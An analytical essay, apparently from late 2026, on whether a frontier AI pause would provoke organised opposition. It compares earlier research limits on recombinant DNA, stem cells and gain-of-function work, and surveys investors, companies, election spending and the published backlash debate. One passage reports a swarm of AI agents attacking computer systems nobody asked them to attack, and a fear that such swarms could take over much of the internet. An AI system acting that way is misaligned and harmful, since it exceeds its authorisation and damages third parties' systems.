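A gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), US policy focuses more narrowly on research that alters pathogens in ways that could make them more dangerous. In 2011 two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such work hope it will help with vaccines and show which natural strains to watch. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

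After several accidents at US government laboratories in 2014, scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch founded the Cambridge Working Group. It called for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic pathogens until someone had weighed the risks and benefits. Within weeks, other scientists formed Scientists for Science to argue that researchers could do the work safely under existing rules. That October, the White House stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals.

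The government described this as a pause while it developed a new policy, and it lifted the pause when the policy was ready in December 2017, after three years and two months. After that, the most dangerous proposals needed a special review by the health department before NIH could fund them. Scientists for Science had therefore regained the possibility of funding, but under stricter rules than before. In practice the new system was mild. NIH and other funding agencies decided which proposals to send for review, and the department's panel examined only a handful.

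The politics changed after Covid-19. People disagreed about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. On May 5, 2025, with that question still unsettled, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and to write a new policy within 120 days. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

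The suspension covered much more than research on pandemic viruses. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

The new policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes if it could also cause serious harm to society. These outcomes include making a pathogen easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body will review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban has no end date, but the White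 House must review the policy at least every four years.

Scientists objected, though mostly in statements and interviews. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities instead. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Even Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, worried that officials could apply this one too loosely or too strictly. Winners who, like him, have doubts about how a policy is carried out may not be much help in defending it.

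Nineteen months after the order, the suspension was still in place. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will be lifted once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline was either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still showed no guidance from NIH. Some projects may remain barred after the suspension is lifted because they fall under the permanent ban.

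### What helped the losers

The stem cell coalition was the only one of the three to take its case to voters, and it had the most sympathetic spokespeople. A parent of a diabetic child could explain in a sentence how the limit might hurt their child. The hope of a treatment was enough to motivate donors and persuade voters, even though none existed yet and so nobody could show that a particular patient would have recovered without Bush's policy.

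The DNA and gain-of-function researchers could also promise medical benefits, but the public mostly heard about their work as a possible danger. People who might one day need a tuberculosis drug don't know that the government has suspended the project that could produce it. The researchers therefore relied on expert testimony, professional societies and private lobbying. This worked in 1977, when Congress was still considering the bills and the evidence was turning in the scientists' favor. It has not worked so far against the 2025 order, which came from a president who already agreed with the researchers' critics.

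Whether researchers had a second source of money or permission mattered at least as much. Stem cell researchers could work in California with state funds while Bush's limit remained in force. In the DNA dispute, by contrast, local governments could also forbid the work. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted some experiments for about seven months in 1976 and 1977. Researchers also had less to gain by moving abroad, because the moratorium was international and other industrialized countries seem to have relaxed their rules at about the same pace as the United States.

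The 2026 gain-of-function policy is harder to avoid than Bush's was. A university that takes any federal life sciences money must check all its projects, including privately funded ones, for banned work and report what it finds. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries the government considers a concern. Banning privately funded research would require new legislation, so a foundation could still pay for an experiment in a laboratory that takes no federal money, but few such laboratories can handle dangerous pathogens.

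Losers who can move their work elsewhere may care less about repeal, so the limit survives but achieves less. Those who can't move have to fight the limit, wait for it to end or stop the work. Stem cell researchers moved some of their work but also fought the limit, partly because state money could not replace everything NIH paid for.

### Who or what ended each limit

These limits did not all end because their opponents defeated them.

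| Limit | Planned end or review | How long it lasted | What ended or loosened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium, 1974 | A conference the next year | 7 months | Scientists replaced it with safeguards, as planned |
| DNA guidelines, 1976 | No clear procedure for revision | About 2½ years before major loosening | Mainly new evidence, with pressure from scientists |
| Stem cell funding limit, 2001 | None | 7 years, 7 months | A new president reversed it |
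| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Until a new policy was ready | 3 years, 2 months | The government replaced it with a review system |
| Gain-of-function suspension, 2025 | Until guidance and a review body exist | 19 months by December 2026 | Still in force |

The stem cell limit is the only one that opponents clearly reversed. Congress never passed Kennedy's bill, so stopping it wasn't a reversal, although stopping a stricter policy can matter as much to the losers as ending an existing one.

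The loosening of the DNA guidelines is the hardest case to classify, because the scientists who judged the risk to be low also wanted to do the research. Still, there is evidence that they were right. NIH tested the original fear by giving mice bacteria that carried DNA from a mouse tumor virus, and found very little danger. Decades of widespread use of recombinant DNA since then have not produced the epidemics that people feared. Pressure from researchers probably made NIH act sooner, but NIH would have had much more trouble justifying the change without the evidence.

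The rules also made that evidence harder to get. Fredrickson writes that they severely limited experiments and so hampered efforts to measure the actual risk. A limit meant to last until people understand a danger needs to allow research that would help them understand it. Otherwise its supporters can keep citing the lack of proof that the work is safe, while its opponents object that the limit prevents anyone from producing that proof.

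A planned end can give the losers less reason to organize, since waiting may take less effort than campaigning. It probably did so in 1974, when scientists knew that a conference would take up the question within months. But a pause that ends when the government finishes a task can last much longer than anyone expected. The 2014 pause took over three years, and after the 2025 suspension, officials missed their own deadline for the follow-up policy by most of a year. The Sanders–Casar bill would also make the end of an AI pause depend on a new department's rules, so its supporters could extend the pause by writing the rules slowly, but a longer delay would give the losers more reason to organize.

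## Who would lose from a frontier AI pause, and how they have organized so far

If frontier AI were paused, some people would lose money, and others would lose a cause, a tool or the hope of a treatment. These pro-innovation constituencies already have lobbyists, super PACs and allies in the White House. They are also divided, because some of the companies with the most to lose have asked for AI to advance more slowly. Their organizing so far is the baseline for judging whether they would mobilize against a pause as *Roe*'s opponents did against that ruling.

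### Accelerationists and investors

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as an online movement of mostly pseudonymous technologists. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. Followers believe technological growth is good and that restraining AI is futile or harmful. Many add "e/acc" to their social media profiles. The movement has no dues or membership rolls, so nobody knows how many followers it has.

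The investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He listed existential risk and the precautionary principle as enemy ideas. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". Someone who believes this would see a pause as a moral wrong. Andreessen would also lose money from a pause, since his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested heavily in AI.

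Not every accelerationist opposes going slower. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

Investors' stakes are easier to measure. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, puts the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026. It also cites estimates that the American AI market's revenue was about $41 billion in 2025 and had passed $100 billion in 2026. Together, the two companies were worth nearly fifty times the market's 2025 revenue. Investors pay such prices because they expect rapid growth, and a long pause would threaten that growth even if every existing product stayed on sale.

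A short delay may not worry investors. On November 30, Anthropic said it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*. The shares had fallen below their initial offering price the week before, so the rise may have had other causes. Investors might react very differently to a halt with no fixed end.

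### The companies that build models and hardware

The leading AI companies have the most direct stake, but a pause would not hurt them equally. If every company had to stop, the leader would keep its position and still earn money from existing models, while a company about to overtake it would lose its chance. All of them would have trouble justifying the computing capacity they had ordered for future models. Their employees often own shares and so have a stake too, though many have signed the appeal for tools to slow AI development.

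Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would lose sales if its customers stopped building bigger models, though they would still need chips to run the models they had. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been at odds with Anthropic's Dario Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Huang has the kind of access to Congress that most membership organizations never get. Parekh reports that he gave closed-door briefings to two House committees at the start of December and was due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

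Data center builders, the construction workers they employ, and the towns that tax them depend on the same demand. The builders are the least popular part of the industry. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and modify them. A pause on releases could hit these developers especially hard. They can't recall a model once people have copied it, so a regulator might demand more proof of safety before release. They have allies among startups and academics, who use open models because they are cheap and easy to study. But open-weight developers have often been on the opposite side from Anthropic, which makes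 it harder for the AI industry to lobby as a single group.

### Businesses, users and patients

Businesses that use AI would mostly lose improvements they had hoped for, since a frontier pause would leave existing models available. General lobbies such as the US Chamber of Commerce represent them, and the Chamber opposes many AI rules but has many other priorities. Ordinary users are far more numerous and have no comparable organization. The best evidence on whether they would form one comes from OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner.

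When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested on Reddit and X, many under the slogan #keep4o. Some had built their work around the model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though at ChatGPT's size that could be several hundred thousand people. Protesters gathered about 20,000 signatures on a petition and filled the chat during an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but this time the company went ahead with the retirement.

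Users can organize quickly when they lose a model they are attached to. In August they also had some power because subscribers could cancel. But the protests produced no lasting organization with staff or a budget, and they targeted a company's product decision. The protesters were also losing a model they already used, whereas a pause would keep them from getting models they had never tried, which is closer to a forgone gain.

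Patients have more at stake than most users if AI speeds up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay calling for slower progress, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On that view, even a justified delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Medical researchers would also lose a tool, though a pause that covered only the most capable general models would leave them many specialized ones.

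No major patient organization appears to have campaigned against an AI pause so far. Patient groups did a great deal to support California's stem cell ballot measure, but they were defending a particular line of research and had a specific vote to win. No single group has the same reason to defend an AI model that might help with every disease.

### Officials who worry about China

Some officials think the United States would lose the most from a pause. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman gave his position some support by accusing American companies of "fearmongering" and saying China had no plans to slow down. But the same week, China's minister of state security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

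These officials already hold power, so they don't need to recruit members or raise money. They are also awkward partners for some of the companies, because an official who wants to keep the best chips out of China will disagree with Nvidia about exports even if both oppose a pause.

### From SB 1047 to the fight over state laws

The first big contest between these groups and supporters of AI safety rules was over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have sued if a model caused a catastrophe.

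OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Open-weight developers feared liability for what other people did with their models, although amendments later limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. Anthropic won changes it had sought and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it.

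The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Opponents blocked the stricter bill and delayed regulation by a year, but they did not prevent it.

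By then the industry's allies were trying to block state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, along with children's safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitation. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

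The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to block state laws, voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail. But the result does show that an industry with the president's support could not hold its allies together when state officials and parents' groups opposed it.

Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that passed them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the industry still needed Congress to act. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a single national framework as the main demand behind the industry's election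 spending. The companies argued that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China.

This record is mostly about rules much weaker than a pause. The industry turned first to a governor, then to Congress, then to the president and finally to elections, as each route closed or fell short.

### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network had no mass membership, so it depended on a few very rich donors staying interested.

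Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded its main rival, Public First, a few months later. Public First favored stronger safeguards. Both networks had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition limits how the nonprofit can use the money, but such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns.

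The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

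Leading the Future defeated its best-known target despite being outspent almost two to one, which might frighten other politicians considering AI laws. But the voters chose a candidate who supported AI safety, and Bores later argued that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Many things besides AI decide a primary, so the result is weak evidence of what the district's voters thought of regulation.

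After the primaries the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described Leading the Future that month as losing donors. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network may also have held back because it wanted allies in both parties, and a group with that aim gains little from choosing sides in the races that decide which party controls Congress.

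Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November went to a losing candidate. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same election, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway. Still, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape several important races.

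The clearest defeat came in votes on data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is strong evidence that many communities don't want data centers nearby, but weaker evidence that they support a pause. A voter who worries about noise, water or electricity bills might be happy for the same company to train the same model in another state.

Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, down from its original $100 million but more than it spent in the whole general election.

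### Why the spending totals differ

Totals for AI money in 2026 ranged from about $50 million to $250 million across news reports, mostly because they included different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, on both sides of the regulation fight | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |
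| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending in the general election | Stan |
| $7.4 million | The same spending, up to October 26 | Bot Mutiny |

The $250 million total comes from Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (2026). About $170 million of it came from the cryptocurrency industry, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. This is consistent with the $79 million figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because that figure also comes from White's tracker.

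Spending in the primaries and Leading the Future's spending in the general election add up to about $61 million. The remaining $18 million was presumably spent by Public First in the general election and by smaller groups. Donations were much larger than spending on congressional races because some of the money was not spent, paid for other work or went to groups that could not use it for elections. Meta had also set up super PACs for state races, which a count of House and Senate seats leaves out.

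Two smaller differences are harder to explain. Sledge puts the networks' combined spending on the Bores primary at $21.3 million, while the amounts Stan gives for each side add up to about $23 million. The two may have counted different affiliated committees. The $4.8 million for South Carolina looks too large for Sledge's 5 percent, which would be about $3 million if the groups had spent $60 million by then. Some of that money may have come after his count, or the race may not yet have been rated as competitive.

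The totals leave out the industry's ordinary lobbying, and some of Leading the Future's own spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny cites *The Intercept*'s finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

### The slowdown proposals split the industry

In mid-September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

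Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the access that employees have, that democratic countries then coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so even the strongest supporters of pacing in the industry were not yet asking for a pause.

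Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal, according to Lexie White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Altman said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, liked the idea of evaluators but said the industry also had to spread AI's benefits faster, and that "a handful of entities" should not control AI. His concern suggests a conflict between the leading developers and almost everyone else. If the leaders write the rules for slowing down, competitors may suspect them of protecting their lead.

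David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council on science and technology, made that accusation directly. He told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down, but he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or creating a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought lawsuits over harmful products and pressure from customers already gave companies enough reason to be careful. In an interview, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

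Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, so AI companies may not be able to slow down together without the government's help. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Each company can slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers and staff to a rival that did not.

Trump rejected the idea more bluntly. He called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, and then wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump and his allies considered the warnings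 overblown or self-serving and saw AI mainly as a contest with China.

The White House accepted some oversight. The September accord included supervision by company boards, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were considering giving it legal force. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. On December 3 the administration's task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Companies were to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but the accord was still not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

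By October the argument had moved to a draft bill that Sacks said Anthropic had written. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He repeated the objection on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he estimated leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold.

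The objection has some force. A startup that trained a model with 10²⁴ operations and tripled its computing every year would cross the threshold in a little over two years, even if the leaders were far ahead by then. Congress could raise the threshold over time, but a rising threshold might miss dangerous models if developers learn to do more with less computing. The argument also helps opponents recruit small companies to fight a rule aimed at large ones.

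Both leading companies went further on the same day, November 30. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's call for capability limits, in which the company also described it as "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Brockman had asked for shared limits only weeks after an election in which he was a leading donor to the network that opposed strict rules. The two positions are compatible if he wants the labs or the federal government to set the limits and the states to stay out, but they make it hard to predict which side he would fund if Congress took up a pause.

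People who want an actual pause thought the proposals fell well short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon and said it had to stop, not slow down a little. He supposed that AI might need six more generations to become dangerously capable. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Under the legal version, they could add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, since researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

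In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. But if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. So even some of the strongest supporters of a pause would end it under conditions that its opponents say already exist.

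## Whether they would mobilize as Roe's opponents did

People who expect a frontier AI pause to go the way of *Roe* are arguing by analogy. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A pause would impose losses that people feel strongly.
2. The people who bear those losses could organize.
3. They would find politicians, judges or officials willing to act for them.
4. The pause's supporters would relax once they had it.
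5. The new balance between the sides would weaken the pause or end it.

If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 33 percent chance. That figure leaves out other ways a pause could fail, for instance if a new president disliked it.

### Who would feel a loss

The same pause could leave most users indifferent, because they would keep the models they already have, while infuriating most investors, who would lose the growth they paid for when they bought their shares.

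The number of people with money at stake is also growing. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, 2026), so pension funds and ordinary savers can now buy them. OpenAI has said it won't go public this year.

These stakes could justify far more spending on opposition than there has been so far. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects a one-year pause to cut its value by 5 percent, or $50 billion. A campaign that lowered the chance of the pause by five percentage points would be worth $2.5 billion to the company. By comparison, AI super PACs spent about $79 million on congressional races in 2026.

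Money ties people to a cause less strongly than belief does, though. An investor who expects a long pause can sell the shares and buy something else, while people who thought abortion was wrong had no similar way out. But anyone who buys those shares cheaply stands to gain even more if the pause ends, so the financial motive would pass to the new owners. Accelerationists who regard delay as a form of killing come closest to the conviction of *Roe*'s opponents, but it is unclear how many would do more than post about it.

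### Money without parishes

Opponents of an AI pause have nothing like the network of parishes that the Catholic bishops used against abortion reform. Construction unions may come closest, since they have members across the country who build data centers, but a halt to training would matter to them only if it also stopped construction. AI companies' employees could volunteer, but many signed the July appeal for tools to slow AI.

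The public would probably support a pause at first. A survey estimate from 2023, quoted in the discussion of *Pausing AI might be good policy but it’s bad politics*, put support for a pause on AI research at 51 percent and opposition at 25 percent. YouGov's polls found support of 58 to 61 percent. These figures are old, and few respondents had thought hard about what a pause would involve. But this year's votes against data centers don't suggest that the public has warmed to the industry.

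A quarter of American adults is still more than 60 million people, and recruiting one in fifty of them would create a movement of over a million. The opponents lack an institution to recruit them, and the industry's election spending in 2026 did not create one. California's stem cell campaign shows that rich donors can win over voters when patients campaign with them and there is a specific question on the ballot. A pause would give donors neither unless it visibly delayed a treatment.

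### Lobbying without a movement

An industry may not need a movement. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses get their way most often on questions that few voters follow. Elections about AI now get more attention than that, but few voters would follow the details of a pause, such as how to measure a model's capability, which training runs count, whether the military is exempt and how many inspectors the regulator can hire.

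A pause could weaken even if its rules stayed the same, which political scientists call "drift". Suppose a pause bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and better methods let developers get the same result each year with a third of the previous year's computing. After two years, a legal run just under the limit would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing when the pause began. Opponents could weaken the pause without winning a single vote if they kept the regulator from lowering the limit.

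This is the most convincing version of the analogy with *Roe*, because exceptions and funding limits eroded the right to abortion long before the Court ended it. But rivalry between companies would give a pause a safeguard that *Roe* lacked. A company that has stopped training falls behind whenever a rival cheats, so it has a reason to watch its rivals and report them. This safeguard would fail if all the companies wanted the same loophole.

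### Allies in office

Unlike *Roe*'s early opponents, opponents of an AI pause already have powerful allies, including the president. They can also argue that slowing down helps China, regardless of the latest safety evidence.

They may not keep this advantage if a pause comes into force. A pause would require President Trump or a successor to agree to it, two-thirds of both chambers of Congress to override a veto, or the companies to stop by themselves. In each case, some of their current allies would have changed their minds, lost a vote or lost their influence. A forecast based on the politics of December 2026 is therefore probably too pessimistic about a pause's first months.

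It may be about right for later years, because a pause that followed a frightening accident could lose support as the fear faded, much as Prohibition did after World War I.

### Whether the supporters would relax

Few people could say that a pause had saved them, so its supporters would probably relax. Its coalition would also be unusually mixed. Some supporters fear extinction, while others worry about jobs, electricity bills or the power of technology companies. Those who joined because of a nearby data center might not care about a limit on training.

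New incidents might keep supporters alert during a pause, since companies would still be running their existing models. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a series of hacks, some only suspected of involving AI, made recent warnings seem more urgent. More such attacks would remind people why they had wanted a pause, but opponents would cite them as proof that it wasn't working.

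### How much opposition a pause would add

*Roe* surprised anti-abortion groups that had just won in their own states. The AI industry is already fighting state laws, so a pause could not surprise it in the same way and is less likely to *cause* a surge in opposition like the one after *Roe*. This helps the pause's supporters little, because a policy's survival depends on the total opposition it faces, including opposition that existed beforehand.

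Some of the companies might oppose a pause half-heartedly. A halt that binds every competitor would hurt each of them less than stopping alone, and their leaders have publicly said that going slower is worth the sacrifice. Amodei rejects a pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Executives who have said such things would find it awkward to lead a repeal campaign, though trade associations could run one for them.

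*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that because the industry fought even SB 1047 so hard, supporters gain little by appeasing it and should propose a pause. But Governor Newsom signed the milder SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, so asking for less did get supporters something. The industry seems to resist larger threats more strongly, and a pause would be the largest threat yet.

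### The published debate about backlash

Nora Belrose made an early version of the backlash argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), part of an online debate about pausing AI. Belrose predicted that when and how to lift a pause would become a "highly politicized culture war issue" with little connection to the state of safety research. Belrose also predicted that companies would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and that the least cautious researchers would take jobs in countries that had not paused.

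Belrose also described how a pause could end without much of a campaign by the losers. If only some countries paused, the others would catch up, and pressure to resume would grow until governments abruptly lifted the pause. Chips would have kept improving, so developers could suddenly train much larger models, a problem known as hardware overhang. Alexander (2023) describes a related worry in *Pause For Thought*, that the companies most concerned about safety would be the most likely to obey and would fall behind the rest.

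Supporters of a pause answer that they want an agreement among many countries. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) calls for a long pause under such an agreement because nobody knows how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable. The agreement would meet the objection about rivals if governments could reach it. Belrose doubts that they could, and would oppose it even if they did, fearing that enforcing it would require a dangerously powerful global authority.

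Three years later, Belrose's prediction about politics looks partly right, although there has been no pause. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to race ahead with calls for public oversight from Barack Obama and Kamala Harris. But the parties have not fully divided over the issue. In the spring of 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centers. Republican senator Josh Hawley sympathized with their concerns, while Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the idea within hours.

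Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, took that episode as a warning to people who care about AI safety. Leicht expects the backlash to begin when advocates demand a pause, before anyone adopts one. Politicians who want to look moderate can condemn the idea at little political risk, and safety advocates will have tied their cause to the fringes of both parties. If the coalition somehow wins, Leicht thinks it will pass a "second best" pause that covers only the United States, because people worried about jobs or the environment outnumber those worried about extinction and don't need to wait for a treaty. Computing, money and talent would then regroup abroad.

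*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that Leicht's argument assumes a fixed political climate, when concern about AI is growing quickly. It also notes that the data center bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections, and predicts that national security officials would resist any pause that applied only to Americans. Its sharpest objection is that Leicht needs safety advocates to be strong enough to popularize a pause but too weak to influence its terms. Leicht answered in the comments that this is quite plausible, because a minor partner can help a movement grow without being able to make it hold out for something as demanding as a treaty.

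Later events partly supported each side. Leicht had written that no moderate group was waiting to benefit from the radicals' demand. By September the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for slower development, which looks much like a moderate version of that demand. But alarming incidents with AI agents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic explain the timing better than the protests do. When Amodei presented his plan for legislation in November, he distinguished it from a pause, much as Leicht had said moderates would. Leicht has the stronger argument on the narrower point, because small coalition partners often get a slogan adopted without the details they wanted, and a pause depends heavily on its details.

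### Four forms of pause

The form of a pause would affect who fought it and what they would need to do to end it.

| Form | Likely opponents | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Company agreement | Rivals outside it, shareholders, antitrust enforcers | One company resumes training |
| Executive order | Companies in court, donors in the next presidential race | A judge blocks it or a president revokes it |
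| Statute | Almost every losing group, especially before it passes | Repeal, expiry, budget cuts or a loose threshold |
| Treaty | Senators, defense officials, countries that want the business | Withdrawal or secret cheating |

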